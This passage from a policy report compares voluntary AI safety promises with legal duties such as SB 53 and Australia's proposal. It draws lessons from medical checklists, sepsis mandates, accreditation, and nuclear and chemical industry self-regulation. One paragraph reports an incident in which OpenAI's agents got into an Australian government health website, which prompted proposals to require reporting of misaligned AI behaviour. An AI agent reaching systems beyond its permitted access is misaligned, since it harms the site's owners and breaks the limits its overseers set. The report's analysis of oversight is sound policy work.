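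Bonta argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, a developer could be penalized for breaking a voluntary promise, even where no law required it to make one. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but it also wants the court to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits. A ruling for the state might lead developers to keep their promises more carefully or to promise less.

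The state's suit accuses OpenAI of running its tests unsafely, rather than of skipping them. A company could carry out every evaluation in its framework and still cause harm through poor containment, so a count of completed tests would make it look safer than it was.

### Australia's proposed duties

Australia's plan of 10 November 2026 would go further than SB 53 by requiring developers to allow independent evaluation of their models. According to Piper Alderman, developers would also have to maintain security controls, identify and manage serious risks, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and adapt as the standards change. The government has not yet defined a frontier AI company or a serious risk, explained how much access evaluators would get, or decided whether directors or senior officers could face personal penalties.

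The plan followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website. A review of the incident recommended that the government consider making it compulsory to report misaligned behaviour by AI systems within fixed deadlines. It also recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. A parliamentary committee had earlier proposed limiting the use of voluntary disclosures in enforcement. The government accepted the review's recommendations, but its announcement of the new duties did not mention such protections.

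New York's experience suggests this detail could matter a great deal. Employers there had reason to hide an audit that someone might use against them in court, and a developer might be slow to record a near miss for the same reason. But with too much protection, a company could escape the consequences of carelessness by reporting it promptly. The government has not said how much protection it will offer, and since there is no law yet, the plan provides no evidence about compliance.

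### Government testers without compulsory powers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test models largely by agreement with developers. The developers' willingness to cooperate is therefore some evidence of how they respond to the state when it does not threaten them.

All sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments joined a consortium run by the US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. But Wang and colleagues found public evidence that only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Such testing required more of a company than showing support by joining the consortium, because the company gave up some control over what government testers might find.

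A voluntary agreement also leaves the developer with much of the bargaining power. The UK institute cannot compel a company to submit a model, so the company can influence which version the testers see, how long they have, and whether they can switch off the model's safeguards. The testers also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. But a company that expects help rather than punishment may be more open about its model's weaknesses. Australia's plan would test how much this matters, because its AI Safety Institute would work alongside a regulator with the power to penalise.

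The UK institute, a government body, also gives away Inspect, its software for building and running safety evaluations. Developers are not required to use it. If engineers at frontier developers choose it for their daily work, that would be evidence against the idea that technical staff dislike whatever comes from the state. It would not show that they accept the government's view of what to test, because users can write their own tests in Inspect. Download figures do not show who uses the software at frontier developers or whether anyone acts on the results.

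### Comparing the same behaviour

A fair comparison would require knowing how often companies do the same thing when they have promised to and when the law requires it. The existing evidence allows only a rough one.

| Behaviour | Under a promise | Under a legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so before a law required it | SB 53 requires it of large frontier developers |
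| Testing by outsiders | 8 of 16 White House signatories showed evidence of it | 14 of 267 New York employers published an outside audit |
| Publishing safety results | 5 of 16 White House signatories did so | SB 53 requires it of large frontier developers |
| Giving government testers access | 2 of 16 White House signatories had agreements | Australia proposes compulsory independent evaluation, without saying who would carry it out |
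| Pausing when safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic promised this and withdrew the promise | SB 53 and Local Law 144 do not require it |

The rate for outside testing was 50 per cent under the voluntary promises and 5 per cent under the New York law, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A signatory could earn its point by describing some external red-teaming of its main model, whereas a New York employer covered by the law had to publish an independent audit every year. All sixteen signatories had also promised to test, but nobody knows how many of the 267 New York employers had a duty to. If most of them did, compliance with the law would still look poor.

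Promises and laws show little difference in whether developers publish a framework, because the best-known developers already did. Neither SB 53 nor Local Law 144 requires a company to give up a launch, which is the hardest thing to ask of one, so the evidence is weakest on the commitment for which a legal penalty might matter most. Wang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that there was little empirical evidence for the strengths or weaknesses of either approach.

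### Why good records can mislead

The companies that make promises are not a random sample. The first seven White House signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 per cent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten. The forum may have helped its members, because it publishes guidance on safety frameworks. But its members are also among the richest developers, and companies that already tested their models would have found it easiest to sign early. If only companies that would have tested anyway sign a promise, signatories will test more than other companies even though the promise has no effect.

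Laws can get undeserved credit in a similar way, because legislators often write existing good practice into law. Suppose five of eight companies covered by a new law published safety results the year before it took effect, and all eight did so the year after. If the number also rose from two to four among eight similar companies outside the law, publication was becoming more common anyway, and a better estimate of the law's effect is one company, not three. SB 53's revenue threshold would allow this kind of comparison, although there are few companies on either side of it, and those below it also have less money to spend on testing.

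Promises and laws also affect each other. Companies agreed to follow the 2023 commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the 2026 accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. A company may therefore keep a promise partly because it fears that breaking it would lead to a stricter law, in which case the threat of regulation deserves some of the credit. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, which makes a federal law seem less likely and may weaken this motive in the United States, although California and Australia are pushing for regulation.

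These cases also provide little evidence about whether engineers prefer their peers' rules. The White House secured the 2023 commitments, company executives signed them, and each company wrote its own framework. No professional society or research community wrote any of the promises compared here. The evidence is mainly about what companies, rather than their technical staff, will do with and without a legal penalty.

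## What does medicine show about peer guidelines, accreditation and mandates?

Medicine allows a much closer comparison of peer standards with state mandates than AI does. Like engineers at frontier AI developers, doctors are skilled staff in organisations they usually don't run. Their professional bodies write detailed protocols, and governments sometimes order hospitals to follow protocols for the same kinds of work. Hospitals also record deaths and complications, so researchers can follow a standard through all four levels of adoption, the last being whether patients became safer. Doctors strongly prefer guidelines written by other doctors, but that preference has predicted their behaviour poorly, and both voluntary programmes and mandates have had mixed results.

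### Whose guidelines doctors trust

A clinical practice guideline recommends how to diagnose or treat a condition, and is usually not binding. *Internists' Attitudes about Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Tunis, Hayward and colleagues, 1994) surveyed 1,513 members of the American College of Physicians, a professional body for specialists in adult medicine. Eighty-two per cent had confidence in the college's guidelines, and 6 per cent in those of Blue Cross and Blue Shield, a group of health insurers.

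An insurer saves money when doctors order fewer tests, so the gap may reflect suspicion of insurers more than loyalty to colleagues. The respondents were also members of the college they were rating. Their confidence cannot have come from close study of its work, because only 11 per cent were familiar with its guideline on exercise treadmill testing. At least 71 per cent therefore trusted the college's guidelines without knowing that one.

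Hayward, Guyatt and colleagues also asked about governments in *Canadian physicians' attitudes about and preferences regarding clinical practice guidelines* (1997). They mailed a questionnaire to 3,000 Canadian doctors in 1994, and 1,878 returned it.

| Who issued the guideline | Very confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's own specialty society | 72% | 7% |
| Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada | 61% | 11% |
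| Provincial college of physicians and surgeons | 49% | 20% |
| Local group of clinicians | 43% | 15% |
| Federal health ministry or agency | 16% | 51% |
| Provincial health ministry or insurance plan | 9% | 64% |
| Private health insurer | 3% | 77% |

This is the clearest evidence that skilled staff prefer their peers' standards to a government's. AI researchers' trust scores from 2019 show no similarly large gap between scientific associations and the European Union.

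The provincial colleges license doctors and can discipline them, yet almost half of the respondents were very confident in the colleges' guidelines, about five times the share for provincial ministries. Canadian doctors were apparently willing to take guidance from a body with power over their careers, as long as other doctors largely ran it.

The doctors may also have distrusted the ministries' motives more than their competence. Fifty-five per cent thought guidelines were developed to cut costs, and the provinces pay for much of the care doctors provide. A government that regulates AI testing doesn't pay for the tests and has no obvious financial reason to want fewer of them, so engineers might be less suspicious of it.

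The gap is sometimes narrower. *Obstetricians and midwives perspective of the alarming high cesarean section rates* reports what Greek clinicians thought would reduce their country's caesarean rate. Of these clinicians, 87.6 per cent supported adopting protocols from medical societies, and 65.4 per cent supported adopting protocols from the government. Most would evidently have accepted either, though they were choosing remedies for a known problem and not rating institutions.

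Most of the Canadian doctors did not use guidelines often, despite their confidence in them. While 81 per cent discussed cases with colleagues daily or weekly, 14 per cent consulted guidelines that often. In the past year, 32 per cent had changed their practice at least once because of a guideline. Hayward and colleagues also found that 78 per cent considered a respected colleague's endorsement very important in deciding whether to adopt a guideline. Endorsement by an organisation they belonged to was very important to 62 per cent, a convenient format to 62 per cent, and the implications for legal liability to 61 per cent.

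The peer who influences a doctor most may be someone she works with, and a national committee may influence her little more than a handy pocket card or the fear of being sued. If engineers are similar, a testing protocol might spread faster through one admired colleague on each team than through the publishing society's prestige.

### Agreeing with a guideline without following it

The survey answers describe what doctors think and what they say they do. In the 1980s, researchers in Ontario checked such answers against hospital records. They surveyed obstetricians and hospitals before and after the release of a nationally endorsed consensus statement that recommended fewer caesarean sections.

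Between 87 and 94 per cent of obstetricians knew about the statement, and between 82.5 and 85 per cent agreed with it. A third of obstetricians and hospitals said they had changed their practice because of it. The caesarean rate that obstetricians reported for women who had already had one fell from 72.2 to 61.1 per cent.

Hospital discharge data showed that caesarean rates were 15 to 49 per cent higher than the obstetricians reported. The rates had been rising before the statement, and the trend changed only slightly afterwards.

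Some obstetricians may have thought they were following the recommendations when they weren't, since they answered only 67 per cent of questions about the content correctly. But ignorance cannot fully explain their behaviour, because most already agreed with the recommendations before the statement came out. The researchers concluded that a guideline can make doctors consider changing, but that rapid change probably also needs incentives or the removal of disincentives. A doctor who agrees that most women can safely avoid a second caesarean may still schedule one if she fears a lawsuit or expects to be short of staff that night.

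In the compliance model, the obstetricians already had a high v (their own belief in the rule), and the statement did not reduce c (the burden of following it). This result is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which laboratory staff say they support a safety practice. There is more reason to be cautious when staff say they carry it out, because the obstetricians who misreported their own rates had no obvious reason to lie to a researcher.

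### One checklist in three settings

Hospitals later adopted the World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist under several different arrangements, which lets us compare the arrangements. The checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms, for example, that they have the right patient, that she has had any antibiotics she needs, and that nobody has left a sponge inside her. An organisation of governments issued the checklist, but its content is a peer standard because surgeons and anaesthetists helped design it.

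| Setting | Why hospitals used it | Preparation | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide, 2007–08 | They joined a pilot study | Local leaders, training and site visits | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario, 2008–10 | The province planned to publish each hospital's compliance | Left to hospitals, with no required team training | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| South Carolina, hospitals that finished the programme | They volunteered | Local tailoring, observation and coaching | 3.38% (2010) | 2.84% (2013) |
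| South Carolina, other hospitals | Did not finish the programme | Varied | 3.50% (2010) | 3.71% (2013) |

The death rates in different rows are not comparable. Ontario's figures include day surgery, which is rarely fatal, while South Carolina's cover only patients admitted to hospital. The changes within each row are more informative.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, ran the pilot in cities that included Toronto, New Delhi, Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell, and the complication rate also fell, from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. They also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics in time and counting sponges. Teams completed all six for 34.2 per cent of patients before and 56.7 per cent after.

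Teams in the pilot therefore still missed at least one step for more than four patients in ten, even with a local investigator leading the project and a full-time data collector on site. Deaths also fell more than one might expect from such a partial improvement. Better teamwork could explain this, but staff may also have worked more carefully, as people often do when they know someone is studying them. The pilot had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes during the year might have contributed too.

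### Ontario's requirement

Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist quickly after the pilot. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted the checklist with three months after, with a gap of several months between the two periods. The study covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations.

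The small drop in deaths was not statistically significant, and complications hardly changed (3.86 per cent before and 3.82 per cent after). The results are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. Ontario's checklist may have saved some lives, but it almost certainly did not halve deaths as the pilot seemed to. Critics replied that a few months was too short for surgical teams to change their habits.

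Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations between April and June 2010, and in at least 98 per cent after that. Lucian Leape of Harvard questioned such self-reported compliance in an editorial on the study, and The Hospitalist ran extracts from the editorial under the title *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A hospital typically asked a coordinator, often a nurse, to record whether the team had completed the checklist. That record does not show whether the surgeon stopped to listen or the team mumbled through the items while draping the patient.

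Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, but where teams fully completed it in only 39 per cent of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose teams completed every item. This doesn't prove that thoroughness saves lives, because teams may skip items in emergencies, when the patient is already more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues thought this kind of bias probably explained much of the poor result among the other patients.

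Ontario hospitals that adopted the surgical checklist early did not improve more than those that waited. Urbach and colleagues assumed that the early adopters were more enthusiastic, so the comparison is a rough test of whether Ontario's result was disappointing because surgeons forced to use a checklist use it badly. It gives no support to that explanation, but the test is weak, since even the early hospitals may have been preparing for public reporting.

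Hospitals' preparation may matter more than their willingness to use the checklist. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 reported a special intervention or educational programme, but the province required no formal team training and did not standardise how hospitals introduced the checklist. Apart from the pilot, the studies that had found large benefits either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists.

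Ontario's rule was also mild, since it only required hospitals to disclose a number they calculated themselves. In that respect it is more like California's SB 53 than a licence that an inspector can withdraw. Its failure to produce a clear benefit is therefore evidence against relying on self-reported compliance, but much weaker evidence against mandates in general.

### South Carolina's volunteers

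South Carolina tried persuasion and coaching. Its hospital association and a Harvard team invited every hospital in the state to join a twelve-step programme, in which staff adapted the checklist to local conditions, tried it on a small scale, and watched and coached one another. Each hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives, according to the *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, so managers were committed to the project from the start. Engineers at AI companies who are willing to do safety testing often lack that commitment from their managers.

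*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compared the 14 hospitals that had finished the programme by December 2013 with 44 others in the state. The two groups had similar trends in deaths before the programme began. By 2013 the death rate had fallen by 0.54 percentage points in the hospitals that finished and risen by 0.21 points in the others, though the rise was not statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the gap was 22 per cent.

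Hospitals chose whether to join the programme and whether to continue, which weakens the 2017 study's comparison. *Surgical team member assessment of the safety of surgery practice* (2015) surveyed staff at 38 participating hospitals, so about two dozen had probably started the programme but not finished it by the end of 2013. The 2017 study would have grouped these with the hospitals that never joined, and compared both with hospitals that completed a demanding programme.

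A hospital with stable management and enough nurses is more likely to finish the twelve steps and also to reduce deaths in other ways. The similar trends before 2010 make it less likely that the hospitals that finished were already improving faster than the others. Those trends can't rule out a later change, such as the arrival of a new chief of surgery who promoted the checklist and also replaced the worst equipment.

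The programme can also be judged by the death rate across the whole state, including the hospitals that did not finish. The fourteen finishers performed nearly 40 per cent of South Carolina's inpatient surgery, according to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post surgical deaths*. If the two groups are weighted by their share of surgery, the statewide death rate fell from about 3.45 per cent to about 3.36 per cent, or 0.09 percentage points. Among comparable patients in Ontario, those admitted to hospital, deaths fell from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent, or 0.13 points, which was also not significant. On this crude measure, South Carolina's voluntary programme did no better than Ontario's mandate.

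The measure understates the programme's benefit in South Carolina if deaths would otherwise have risen everywhere as they did at the 44 other hospitals. The hospitals that finished the programme would then have done 0.75 points better than they would have without it, or about 0.3 points across the state. This estimate assumes that the other hospitals show what would have happened to the finishers without the programme, which is doubtful because the hospitals selected themselves. Inviting hospitals at random would have settled the question. Urbach and colleagues observed in 2014 that no randomised trial had yet shown that the checklist works, although such a trial was feasible.

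Most of the state's surgery took place in hospitals that did not complete the programme, which limited its overall effect even if it worked very well in the hospitals that did. A voluntary AI testing standard would have the same weakness, because developers could choose not to follow it.

Results from other places do not consistently favour either arrangement. In Scotland, every acute surgical hospital introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 36.6 per cent relative fall in surgical deaths alongside the introduction, with no similar trend among patients who did not have surgery. The checklist was only one part of the programme, so it may not account for the whole fall. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a study of 426 sites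 in 28 European countries that found no clear relationship between checklist use and death rates within individual countries.

Professional backing does not guarantee that a checklist will be used carefully. Colorado's hospital association, its medical society and a major liability insurer adapted the surgical safety checklist together in 2010. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, a later observational study, found that surgical teams did not fully follow it.

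### New York's sepsis rules

New York took a firmer approach to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, under pressure from a patient's family rather than the medical profession. Rory Staunton, aged 12, died of sepsis in April 2012 after his paediatrician and an emergency department missed the signs, and his parents campaigned for new rules, as *Reducing the burden of preventable deaths from sepsis in Canada* recounts.

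In 2013 New York ordered hospitals to adopt sepsis protocols. *Time to treatment and mortality for clinical sepsis subtypes* describes the treatment they had to include. Within three hours, staff had to measure lactate in the blood (a sign of how badly the body is coping), take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. They had six hours for further steps, such as giving intravenous fluids to patients with low blood pressure. Hospitals also had to report their deaths, and the state publicly identified those that did better or worse than expected. In the compliance model's terms, New York used a legal duty to appeal to hospitals' concern for their reputation, a motive people usually associate with peers.

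*Decoding Sepsis* summarises the results for 91,357 patients at 183 hospitals over 27 months. Staff completed the three-hour steps for 53.4 per cent of patients at first and 64.7 per cent later. Completion of the six-hour steps rose from 23.9 to 30.8 per cent. The death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 28.8 to 24.4 per cent.

Compliance under this law was far below what Ontario's hospitals claimed for their checklist, yet the fall in deaths was much larger. The lower figures may be more accurate, because a time stamp on a blood test is harder to fake than a tick on a form. A regulator can also use a figure of 65 per cent to see where to push for improvement, but learns almost nothing from one of 99 per cent.

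The fall in deaths calls for some caution because these figures compare New York only with its own past. When a law makes staff look harder for a disease, they also find milder cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis and 29 of them die. If it then also diagnoses 20 milder cases, and one of those patients dies, its death rate falls from 29 to 25 per cent even though treatment has saved no additional lives. Adjusting for severity removes some of this effect, but perhaps not all. Hospitals can also lower their in-hospital death rates by transferring patients who later die elsewhere, as *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality at US Safety-Net and Non–Safety-Net Hospitals* discusses.

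SEP-1, a federal measure with a similar aim, had a more disappointing result. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid introduced it in late 2015 to score hospitals on early sepsis treatment. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* covers 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals, from two years before the measure began to two years after. Lactate testing rose immediately. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics kept rising as it had before, and the share of patients who died in hospital or left for a hospice did not improve.

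Hospitals thus ran a cheap, easily recorded test more often, with no sign that patients benefited. Designers of AI testing rules should expect a similar result. If a regulator counts completed evaluations, companies will probably complete more of them, starting with the cheapest.

### What accreditation adds

Hospital accreditation is the closest medical equivalent to the independent audits in the White House accord of 2026. The best-known accreditor in the United States is the Joint Commission, a private organisation.

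*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five found none, and none concluded that accreditation did harm overall. But the studies linking accreditation to lower death rates covered only two schemes, the Joint Commission's and a Danish one. Several compared hospitals that met the standards well with hospitals that met them badly. Because good hospitals tend to meet standards, such a comparison can show that accreditors recognise quality even if accreditation doesn't improve it.

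Two national studies show how a study's method can affect its findings on accreditation. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attack and stroke fell after hospitals gained accreditation, but it compared the same hospitals before and after. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a controlled analysis and found no significant gain in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. Deaths in hospital may even have risen. The researchers considered whether accredited hospitals had begun to attract sicker patients, but deaths from heart attack also increased, which made that explanation less convincing. The two countries' schemes also differ, so the method may not explain the whole disagreement.

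Accreditors also study their own programs. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) examined whether Joint Commission accreditation was associated with better care, and Joint Commission staff were part of the research team. Their involvement does not make the findings wrong, but AI auditors will have the same interest in showing that audits work. Developers and governments would do well to have someone else evaluate the auditors before audits become routine and leave no unaudited companies for comparison.

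### From hospitals to AI laboratories

AI engineers, like doctors, will probably endorse guidelines more than they follow them. Ontario's obstetricians agreed with the caesarean guideline but changed their practice little, even though they had years of training, a duty to each patient and a licence to lose. Engineers have fewer of these reasons to follow a guideline they agree with. Software that blocks untested releases could narrow the gap between agreement and practice, but mainly for automated tests.

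A developer that reports on its own testing is in the same position as the Ontario hospitals, which counted their own checklists and reported near-perfect compliance. A regulator or professional body could learn more by watching a small sample of tests, or by asking independent testers to repeat them, than by collecting a completed form for every model.

The finding that doctors trust their own institutions is harder to apply to AI. The Canadian colleges that scored well can take away a doctor's right to practise, and they earned their standing over generations. AI has no comparable institution yet. Engineers might come to trust a new body of peers as much as doctors trust theirs, but the medical surveys give no reason to expect that to happen quickly.

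Medicine also has far more outcomes to study than frontier AI does. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in death rates like the one in the checklist pilot, researchers need about 3,600 patients before the change and 3,600 after it. To detect a fall as small as Ontario's, they would need about 294,000 in each period, nearly three times as many as the whole province supplied. Frontier developers release only a few models each year, so researchers will have to use substitute measures, such as how often outside testers find a dangerous flaw that the company's own tests missed.

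The evidence behind the standards also differs. Surgeons know that operating on the wrong patient causes harm and that checking each patient's identity helps prevent it. Nobody has comparable evidence that a model that passes today's evaluations will be safe in use.

Surgical checklists differ from AI safety testing most in the burden on the employer and the effect of competition. A surgical team loses a few minutes to a checklist, and no rival hospital gains from the delay as a rival AI developer might. Hospitals still struggled to get full compliance, even though the checklist protected the patient in front of the team. An AI developer's staff would be protecting strangers, and the burden on their employer would be much greater. Neither the coaching in South Carolina nor the public reporting in Ontario had to overcome these obstacles.

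## What happened when other hazardous fields regulated themselves?

Several hazardous fields have let scientists or companies write at least some of their own safety rules. This seems to have worked fairly well in nuclear power and badly in chemicals, largely because the two industries differed in what could happen to a company that ignored the rules. Both are closer to frontier AI than medicine is, because their safety measures can cost far more than a surgical checklist and mostly protect people outside the company.

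| Field | Who wrote the rules | What happened to refusers | What people measured | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists, then a federal funding agency | Colleagues' disapproval, later loss of grants | Little about compliance | Paid for much of the research |
| Nuclear power | An institute run by the power companies | A poor private grade, dearer insurance, pressure on the chief executive | Plant performance and emergency shutdowns | Licensed and inspected plants, and could close them |
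| Chemicals | A trade association | Almost nothing | Toxic emissions | Made companies report emissions |
| Electricity | An industry association | Nothing in law at first, enforcement later | No clear before-and-after comparison | Approved the standards once they were binding |
| Workplace safety | Government | Legal penalties | Injuries and jobs | Inspected some workplaces at random |

### Recombinant DNA

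In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium might pick up a gene for a toxin and escape from the laboratory. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off the most worrying experiments until someone had assessed the risks. The group had no authority over anyone. Researchers appear to have respected the pause, but nobody was inspecting their laboratories, and the evidence is mainly that no serious breach came to light.

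In February 1975, scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more containment it needed. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed cabinet, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The next year the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines. A university laboratory that broke them could lose its grant, but compliance was voluntary for companies spending their own money.

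The pause itself lasted about seven months, rivals stopped at the same time, and the field was small enough for people to know who was working on what. In the compliance model, the burden (c) was low and the loss of standing among peers (r) was high. The later precautions lasted much longer, and by then a funder was backing the scientists' agreement. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers can agree on a short pause, but weaker evidence that they will follow burdensome rules for years out of respect for one another.

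It is also hard to say whether the guidelines made anyone safer. No known epidemic came from this research, but later work suggested that most of the feared experiments were less dangerous than they had seemed, so there might have been no epidemic even if laboratories had been careless.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", as well as follow stricter government rules. That December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

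The political scientist Joseph Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*, his account of the institute's early history. Officials told him that before the accident at Three Mile Island, each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". The book's title refers to the companies' main reason for cooperating. The public and the government would not tolerate many nuclear accidents and were unlikely to distinguish carefully between good and bad operators, so a company with an excellent plant could lose its business because of a careless operator a thousand miles away. Three Mile Island kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades.

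After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry. According to the commission, INPO by then inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about twenty people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff of other companies who joined for a single inspection. An inspection lasted five or six weeks, including two on site. The inspectors watched staff handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real startups and shutdowns. Their reports were not checklists, because INPO wanted to discourage box-ticking.

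Every site received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them all the grades. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others. At a larger dinner, the institute named and congratulated only the plants graded 1. In the compliance model, this raised r for the person who controlled the budget, whereas a professional society's disapproval usually falls on an engineer with no control over it.

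Poor grades also cost companies money, because the mutual insurer they owned charged lower premiums to plants with better grades. The insurer covered damage to plants and losses from interrupted power, and it expected its customers to belong to INPO. No company ever left INPO, but one that did would have had to show that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would probably have considered dropping it. The companies also had a direct financial interest in one another's safety, since the other companies would ultimately have shared a careless plant's losses.

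INPO could also afford good inspectors. It matched industry salaries, and about 60 of its 400 staff were on long-term loan from the companies. The oil spill commission contrasted INPO's inspectors with government inspectors, who often knew less than the people they inspected.

### The case of Peach Bottom

The institute's methods had their hardest test at Peach Bottom, a plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the government regulator for the company.

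INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, earlier than usual, and gave the plant the lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive, sent a team to check on progress, and met him privately in April 1986. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was also pressing the company, and in June 1986 it imposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of operator errors. That autumn INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

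On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company then investigated and heard allegations that almost every control-room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Some had played video games in the control room.

INPO had been warning the company for 27 months by the time of the order. Its inspectors had expert knowledge, full reports and direct access to the chief executive, but operators still slept on duty. The oil spill commission wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom was still running more than a year after it first received that grade.

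Accounts differ on how much INPO contributed to the shutdown. The oil spill commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting the order. Pate's chronology ties the order to the reports of sleeping operators, and the NRC cited its own earlier assessment of the plant and "other pertinent information". INPO's influence is easier to see after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan mostly blamed the operators, and Pate told the board committee that the plan's changes were unlikely to last without reform at the top. A panel of executives from other companies agreed with him. Several of Philadelphia Electric's top executives eventually lost their jobs.

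The shutdown gave INPO's advice much more force. While the plant was running, managers could accept a bad grade and promise to improve. Once it was closed, they needed the regulator's permission to restart it, and the industry's own experts were publicly known to be dissatisfied. Even then, in December 1987, the company at first refused to show INPO the records of the investigation into the sleeping operators, and relented only after Pate insisted.

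### What the nuclear regulator did with peer inspections

When an industry inspects itself, the government may be tempted to do less. In *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), GAO, Congress's audit office, examined whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations as a substitute for its own inspections and found no evidence that it was. Government inspectors based at each plant had to read INPO's reports but could not keep them or use them as grounds for regulatory action.

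The NRC had cut back in smaller ways. In 1982 it reduced one type of special inspection because INPO was doing something similar. Over roughly two years, it also decided about twelve times not to send the industry a safety warning, because INPO had already sent one. The plants still received the information, but the public did not, since INPO's warnings were confidential. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its own warnings regardless.

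INPO argued for confidentiality because people would be less candid with inspectors if their admissions might appear in a newspaper, and companies would start defending their records when they ought to be looking for faults. This argument is reasonable as long as someone else has the power to inspect and publish. Without a regulator at each plant, outsiders would have had to rely on the industry's own account of its safety.

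According to the GAO report, the special inspections that the NRC cut back concentrated on how a plant was managed. One of them, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in the summer of 1984, failed to detect the potential for a series of equipment failures that followed. The NRC then switched to examining selected safety systems in depth, from design to testing, and looked at management only when it found a fault. An AI auditor who reviews a developer's safety framework without testing its model could similarly miss problems in the model.

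American plants became safer by several measures, including far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns per year than in the 1980s. But the whole industry joined INPO at once, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the regulator was tightening its rules during the same period. Rees judged the institute highly successful, while the oil spill commission said only that it "does appear" to have helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial and has criticised both INPO and the NRC for weak inspections.

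### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the chemical industry as a whole, so American chemical companies also had a reputation to protect. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Jennifer Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public sees as unsafe or untrustworthy.

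The industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with over a hundred recommended practices. Companies had to work towards lower pollution, but the codes did not specify how much lower. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade after the launch it had not expelled any for doing so.

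King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. They could do this because the government had required factories since 1987 to report how much of each toxic chemical they released. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996.

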